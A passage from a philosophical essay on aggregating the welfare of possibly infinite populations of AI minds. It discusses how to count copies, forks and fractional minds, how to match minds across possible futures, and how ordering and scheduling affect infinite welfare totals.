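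Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, construct such numbers. Their function gives an outcome the same value however we rearrange its individuals, and a higher value whenever nobody loses and all but finitely many individuals gain. They prove that a function can have the second property and ignore finite rearrangements only if the possible welfare levels contain no subset ordered like the integers, …, −1, 0, 1, …. This rules out such a function for the soccer team's talents and for welfare that can take any value between 0 and 1. AI minds with only finitely many possible welfare levels would meet the condition.

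When the levels run upward from a lowest one, the function first compares how many individuals are at the lowest level, and fewer is better. If the numbers are equal, it compares the next level, and so on. It stops at the first level that infinitely many individuals occupy and ignores everything above it. In Two Teams, infinitely many people never get a cake, so the function gives every outcome the same value, however many people win. It avoids the paradox by violating Interpersonal Compensation as well as Ex Ante Pareto. In the Social St Petersburg case, it ranks the risky plan's outcome higher unless the first flip is heads, because the safe plan leaves one guest with only 2 units, and the enormous gains of infinitely many other guests cannot outweigh that.

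Some of this insensitivity is hard to avoid. *Maximal sensitivity under Strong Anonymity* (Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber, 2022) combines indifference to all rearrangements with four further assumptions. Together they imply that raising one individual's welfare makes a difference only if all but finitely many others are better off than that individual by at least some fixed amount, and that adding people to an infinite population can never have positive value. A pattern-only view that counts the winners in Two Teams must therefore reject at least one of those four assumptions.

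Even where Dubey and Laguzzi's function ranks outcomes sensibly, its numbers are unsuitable for weighing gambles. They list a countable collection of benchmark patterns and give them weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. An outcome's value is the total weight of the benchmarks it equals or beats. Reordering the list changes the distances between outcomes' values but not their ranking.

Suppose the choice is between giving every mind a welfare of 2 and taking a gamble with an even chance of giving every mind 1 or every mind 3. If the pattern with everyone at 3 comes first on the list, the step from 2 to 3 is worth at least 1/2 and the step from 1 to 2 is worth less, so the gamble has the higher expected value. If the pattern with everyone at 2 comes first, the step from 1 to 2 is larger, so the certain option has the higher expected value. We can't determine which list to use from any fact about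 the minds or their welfare.

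## Counting AI minds and matching them across possible futures

Every method so far starts from a list of individuals and considers how each one fares. With AI minds, it is unclear how many individuals to list and which mind in one future corresponds to which mind in another.

### Do exact copies count separately?

Suppose two computers run the same conscious program on the same inputs, so they go through the same states in step. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether this produces two experiences (the view he calls Duplication) or one (Unification). The question is about experiences, so someone could accept Duplication and still hold that both experiences belong to a single person.

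Bostrom argues for Duplication partly on ethical grounds. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, and torturing someone would do no harm if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed elsewhere. In an infinite universe, chance processes would produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Unification would then imply that nobody can cause any pain or pleasure.

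He also argues that Unification would undermine science. The measured temperature of the cosmic background radiation is about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers would read 3.1 degrees by mistake, but they are rare, so we can normally assume we are not among them. According to Unification, each possible experience of reading a thermometer occurs exactly once, so mistaken readings would be no rarer than correct ones.

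Bostrom found only one explicit opinion in earlier work, Arnold Zuboff's, which favored Unification. Zuboff imagined two identical brains on an operating table while surgeons swap them piece by piece. If you are one of the brains, you never seem to move, but you end up on the other side of the table, so Zuboff concluded that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there are two streams of experience throughout, whoever they belong to.

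Unification could give an infinite population of AI minds a finite total welfare, an advantage Bostrom does not mention. Minds with limited memory and running time can have only finitely many different lives, so if repeats added nothing, their total welfare would be finite and we could calculate expected values in the usual way. But if the universe already contains every one of those lives, nothing we do can change the total, so infinitarian paralysis returns even though the total is finite.

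The same issue arises for a single deterministic program that runs forever on a finite memory, because without new inputs it eventually repeats the same cycle of states. If Duplication also applies to repetitions at different times, each pleasant cycle adds value. If Unification applies instead, repeating the cycle adds no experience.

### When one computer becomes two

If copies count separately, we need to know when a second mind begins. Bostrom imagines splitting the copper wires of a computer that runs a mind. Drawing an imaginary line along the length of each wire changes nothing. We then insert insulation along the line, do the same for every other component, and move the two halves apart. He thinks the second mind appears when the insulation goes in. Before that, current could flow around a blockage in one half by passing through the other. Afterward, each half can compute on its own,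 and moving them apart makes no difference.

This test helps with a puzzle in an online post. *Moral patienthood of simulated minds allows uncountabe infinity of value* describes a program that offers users a separate virtual machine, or simulated computer, for every real number in a range. The program runs only one machine for the whole range, and creates another only when a user gives part of the range different instructions. The post argues that if the one machine runs a happy mind, we can interpret the program as running uncountably many happy minds, a larger infinity than the number of rooms in Hilbert's hotel. The program can also attach a different name to the answers for each number.

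A commenter objects that the extra machines exist only in the program's description of itself. The author replies that any level of description is arbitrary, since there are no virtual machines at the level of semiconductors, and concludes that utilitarians should not count digital minds. Bostrom's test suggests a better answer. The addresses 1.41 and 3.14 share every working part, and neither can compute anything different until the program creates another machine, so they share one mind, however many names are attached to its answers.

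The number of minds is not always clearly a whole number. Suppose a computer's parts are unreliable, but by luck they all work correctly while it runs a conscious program. Bostrom finds it implausible that some exact level of reliability separates full experience from none. He suggests that there could be, say, 0.85 of a mind. The experience would feel the same, but there would be less of it, in the same sense that there is less pain when one person is in pain than when two people are.

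One-to-one matching would compare fractional minds poorly. Half a mind, a quarter, an eighth and so on would fill every room in Hilbert's hotel but add up to one mind. We would have to multiply each mind's welfare by its quantity before adding. This resembles social discounting, but it would not be unfair in the same way, since the weights would measure how much experience there is.

### Keeping one copy or gambling on a hundred

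Even if copies have separate experiences, perhaps the hundredth copy is worth less than the first. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Wei Dai imagines that humanity lives in a simulation with 100 identical copies, and the organization running them is almost out of money. It can keep one copy for certain or gamble on a 1% chance of keeping all 100, with a 99% chance of losing them all. The expected number of surviving copies is one either way, but Dai prefers to keep one for certain.

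One commenter attributes this preference to risk aversion. Another answers that people are risk-averse about money because their first $100 is worth more to them than their last. We would still have to explain why the first copy is worth more than the last. A third says indifference between the two options seems more reasonable if somebody else will certainly keep 50 more copies running.

The third commenter objects to discounting copies in an infinite universe. If infinitely many copies exist elsewhere and extra copies add nothing, shutting down all 100 would be no loss. The commenter rejects that conclusion and prefers both of Dai's options to shutting everything down. The safest assumption is therefore that each copy counts in full, though this makes Dai's preference harder to justify.

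### Pausing, running speed and forks

Pausing a mind should not change the count. A program that an operator stops for a century and then resumes goes through the same states as one that ran without a break. If every restart created a new mind, an operator could turn one life worth 100 into a hundred lives worth 1 each by pausing it 99 times. The total would stay at 100, but average welfare would fall from 100 to 1.

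A mind's running speed affects how much welfare it has, at least if welfare depends on subjective time, the amount of time the mind experiences. Shulman and Bostrom think subjective time is the right measure of what a digital mind gains from a longer life. In *Welfare and felt duration*, Mogensen asks whether welfare depends on subjective or objective time. The answer could determine whether a total is infinite. Tarsney and Wilkinson mention computers that might complete infinitely many operations in a finite time. A happy mind on such a computer could have infinite welfare if subjective time is the right measure, but only finite welfare if objective time is.

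Forking, in which an operator copies a running mind and lets the copies run independently, is harder to deal with. Suppose an AI mind goes through unpleasant training worth −10, and the laboratory then makes copies that each have experiences worth 6. Every copy remembers the training, but it happened only once.

| Number of copies | 1 | 2 | 3 | … | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total if each copy's life includes the training | −4 | −8 | −12 | … | −∞ |
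| Total if the training counts once | −4 | 2 | 8 | … | +∞ |

Counting the training once seems right, because only one computer went through it. But if each copy is a separate individual whose life includes the training, every copy has a life worth −4. An endless line of copies could then be infinitely good when we add up experiences, even though every individual has a bad life. As with Cain's sphere of suffering, we first have to decide what the locations of value are.

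### Futures with no minds in common

Even if we have settled how many minds there are, Pareto and Additivity require the same individuals to exist in both outcomes, and our choices often change who exists. Jonsson notes that many philosophers think almost any human act eventually affects which people are conceived, so two possible futures may end up with nobody in common. The identities of AI minds seem at least as sensitive to our choices. If a laboratory changes a training run, it gets a different model, and every later mind built from that model could differ too.

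Jonsson adapts an example of Parfit's in which a society must choose whether to conserve or deplete a resource. If we apply it to AI minds created one at a time, conservation gives every mind a welfare of 2, while depletion gives the first two minds 3 and every later mind 1. Conservation seems clearly better. But if the two futures contain different minds, no mind gains or loses by the choice, so neither Pareto nor Additivity ranks the futures.

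We could instead prefer whichever future has the higher level of individual welfare. Jonsson objects that this ignores population size. One endless future might have a billion people in each generation, each with a welfare of 2, and another might have ten people in each generation, each with a welfare of 2.1. Someone who cares about total welfare probably shouldn't prefer the second.

Free matching doesn't help either. It implies that adding happy members to an infinite population would leave it only as good as before, which Lauwers and Vallentyne found implausible.

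Another approach uses Pareto when two futures share the same minds, and order or location when they share none. Askell shows that this is inconsistent. She imagines two worlds, each with infinitely many islands of four people. On every island in Clement, three people are happy and one is miserable, while in Stormy these numbers are reversed. Nobody lives in both worlds. In a version with AI minds, the islands could be servers that each run four minds.

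Suppose Clement is at least as good as Stormy. Call Clement's happy minds group A, and divide its miserable minds into two infinite groups, B and C. Divide Stormy's happy minds into two infinite groups, D and E, and call its miserable minds group F. Imagine a double of each world that looks the same server by server, except that Clement's double contains Stormy's minds and Stormy's double contains Clement's.

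| World | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clement | happy | miserable | miserable | – | – | – |
| Stormy | – | – | – | happy | happy | miserable |
| Clement's double | – | – | – | happy | miserable | miserable |
| Stormy's double | happy | happy | miserable | – | – | – |

The doubles differ from the originals only in which minds play which roles, so Clement's double must be at least as good as Stormy's double. But Stormy is better than Clement's double by Pareto, because group E is happier and nobody is worse off. Stormy's double is likewise better than Clement, because group B is happier. So Stormy is better than Clement, which contradicts what we supposed.

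If we instead split Clement's happy minds and Stormy's miserable ones, a similar argument shows that Stormy is not at least as good as Clement. The two worlds are therefore incomparable. Askell proves that any two countable populations with no members in common are incomparable if they have the same lowest and highest welfare levels and each has infinitely many members at both. A future in which one AI mind in a billion suffers could therefore be incomparable with a future in which all but one in a billion suffer.

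One could object again that some rearrangements are impossible, since perhaps a model could not have existed without the model it was built from. Askell replies that the doubles need only be logically possible.

### Counting absent minds as zero

Arntzenius's rule adds up the differences in welfare for everyone who might exist. Wilkinson notes that this requires a value for lives that never happen. The obvious choice is zero, so if a laboratory adds infinitely many minds with a welfare of 1 to an existing population, each contributes 1 − 0 = 1 and the change is infinitely good. Lauwers and Vallentyne wanted this answer. Using zero also works for finite changes, since replacing three minds at 1 with five different minds at 1 is a gain of 2.

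But the rule does not rank conservation above depletion, because the total depends on the order in which we list the minds. Each conservation mind contributes 2, and from the third onward each depletion mind contributes −1. If we alternate between the two kinds, the total rises to infinity. Jonsson points out that if only every tenth mind on the list comes from the conservation future, the total falls to minus infinity, because each block of ten eventually contributes 2 − 9 = −7. For the same reason, the rule cannot rank infinitely many minds at 2 above a different infinite population at 1.

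The rule also makes the zero point of welfare much more important. Lauwers and Vallentyne could move each individual's zero point without affecting a comparison because the individual existed in both outcomes. But an absent mind stays at zero wherever we put the zero point for living minds. If the level above which an AI mind's life is worth living turned out to be two units higher than we had thought, lives we had counted as 1 would become −1. Creating infinitely many of them would change from infinitely good to infinitely bad.

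### Improvements that go in a circle

We could avoid putting a value on absence by comparing only the minds that exist in both futures. If some of them gain and none lose, we would call the change an improvement. The philosopher Larry Temkin showed that this principle can lead to a cycle with only three individuals, though in his example each step benefits just one of them.

Sakamoto (2024), in *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*, shows that the problem remains even if we require all but one of the possible individuals to gain and the remaining one to have no objection. Someone who is absent from either future counts as having no objection. With three AI minds, Sakamoto's construction gives:

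| Future | Mind 1 | Mind 2 | Mind 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Q | 4 | 2 | – |
| R | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| S | 2 | – | 4 |
| T | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| U | – | 4 | 2 |

Minds 1 and 2 are both better off in P than in Q, and mind 3 doesn't exist in Q, so P is better than Q by the principle. Each future is better than the next for the same kind of reason, but U is also better than P, because minds 2 and 3 are both better off in U. This completes a cycle. With a million possible minds, there could still be a cycle even if 999,999 of them gained at each step.

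Assigning absent minds a welfare of zero breaks the cycle. The futures then have totals of 9, 6, 9, 6, 9 and 6, so Q is no longer better than R, which contains an additional mind with a welfare of 5. Sakamoto warns that this solution requires a highly arbitrary assumption about when a life is worth living.

Nor can we say that a mind's presence or absence makes no difference when everyone else fares equally well. Sakamoto proves that this principle conflicts with even the weakest form of Pareto, which applies only when everyone gains. Suppose a laboratory deletes one mind, restores it with slightly higher welfare, and repeats this for each of its minds in turn. On this principle, each deletion and restoration would leave the world as good as before, yet by the end every mind would be better off.

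### Program, order of creation and place

To compare futures mind by mind, we therefore need a label for matching minds across them. The most natural label for an AI mind is its program. If the label also includes all the inputs that a deterministic program receives, two minds with the same label have exactly the same life, so no mind can be better off in one future than in another. If the label leaves out the inputs, infinitely many copies can share it. We could then match the copies however we liked, which brings back the problems with Isomorphism.

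Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear if an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. Treating all copies as one individual would make the matching easy. But that individual could have infinite welfare, and Lauwers and Vallentyne assume in their principles that each individual's welfare is finite.

**Order of creation** works better for conservation and depletion. Jonsson argues that the locations of value are what he calls people at times, where "the third person" means whoever is born third, much as "the president" can mean whoever holds the office. From the third mind onward, each place in the order has a welfare of 2 under conservation and 1 under depletion. Jonsson applies a principle of Vallentyne and Kagan's that ignores finitely many exceptions, so the first two minds don't affect the result.

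He bases this on Parfit's No Difference View, which holds that whether a choice changes who will exist should not matter morally. He also argues that we can affect future people only through their living conditions, so it is natural to think about whoever will live under those conditions. Because he counts whole lives, he avoids wrongly condemning a future in which every moment's total is negative but every life is good.

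Jonsson's basic model has one birth at a time, and he admits that more complicated cases require "a more fluid concept". A data center could start thousands of minds at the same moment, and any order among them would be arbitrary. Numbering the minds also brings back the problem of moving every guest in Hilbert's hotel up one room. If successive minds have a welfare of 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and a laboratory creates one more mind before them with a welfare of 1, the list becomes 1, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Comparing the lists place by place would count the additional happy mind as a loss. Using dates instead of numbers would avoid this unless the new mind delayed all the others.

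Matching minds by **place in space and time** has a similar drawback. Askell describes two more worlds, Balmy and Blustery, which have the same patterns as Clement and Stormy but contain the same people as each other. Everyone who is happy in Balmy is also happy in Blustery, and infinitely many people who are miserable in Balmy are happy in Blustery, so Blustery is better by Pareto. But Blustery has only one happy person on each island, so a comparison by place favors Balmy. An operator could produce the same effect by moving AI minds between servers, and a mind that runs on several servers at once has no single place.

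### The same minds on three schedules

Suppose an operator will run infinitely many AI minds with a welfare of 1 and infinitely many with a welfare of −1, one after another. The operator can alternate them, run two good lives before each bad one, or run two bad lives after each good one. Each schedule eventually runs every mind, and each mind has the same life under all three.

| Minds run so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
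|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total, alternating | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Running total, two good then one bad | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Running total, one good then two bad | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

The first total stays between 0 and 1 forever, the second rises to infinity, and the third falls to minus infinity.

| View | Alternating | Two good, one bad | One good, two bad |
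|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphism | equally good | equally good | equally good |
| Additivity for minds | equally good | equally good | equally good |
| Overtaking, in order of creation | middle | best | worst |
| Ord's infinite totals | 0 or 1 | about ω/3 | about −ω/3 |
| Long-run average | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |

Under additivity, the schedules are equally good because each mind has the same welfare on all of them. Counting absent minds as zero changes nothing, since the same minds exist on every schedule. If we label minds by program and each program runs only once, we get the same answer. If we label them by place, the answer depends on how the operator arranges them, and on a single machine only their order in time can make a difference.

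The order-based answers have extreme consequences once we add probabilities. With Ord's totals, a one-in-a-trillion chance of switching from the alternating schedule to the second is worth about ω divided by three trillion, which is still infinite. The operator should therefore give up any finite number of extra happy lives for that chance, even though switching would make no mind better off.

Defenders of order can reply by changing the example so that each schedule creates different minds. Askell considers two such worlds, each with a house that holds one person at a time. In one world, two happy occupants are followed by a sad one, and in the other, two sad occupants are followed by a happy one. Nobody lives in both worlds. Her first reaction, which many people would share, is that we are morally required to choose the happier house. If it should not matter whether our choice changes who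 exists, someone who accepts this verdict seems to have a reason to prefer two good lives for every bad one even when the minds are the same.

This is the best reply that order-based views have, and it fits our situation, since we rarely know which particular minds our choices will create. But the argument also works in reverse. If every mind fares equally well on all three schedules, it is hard to see what the operator could improve by choosing one of them. If identity doesn't matter, we should then doubt our verdict about the two houses as well. Askell similarly concludes that the houses are incomparable, and her argument about Clement and Stormy shows that we can't prefer the happier house without giving up Pareto or another of her principles. Jonsson's own derivation of people at times assumes that different futures have no individuals in common, which is false of the three schedules.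 His reply is therefore more convincing when different minds would exist than when an operator only reorders the same ones.

The second schedule may appeal to us partly because we think the process could stop. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a permanent shutdown after each mind. The expected total is then about 34 with two good lives for every bad one, 0.5 with alternating lives, and −33 with two bad lives for every good one. But later minds are now less likely to exist, so the schedules no longer treat every mind equally. If we count absent minds as zero and add up each mind's expected welfare, we get the same three totals. An operator who thinks the run might end early therefore has a good reason to put happy minds first, even if order doesn't matter in itself.
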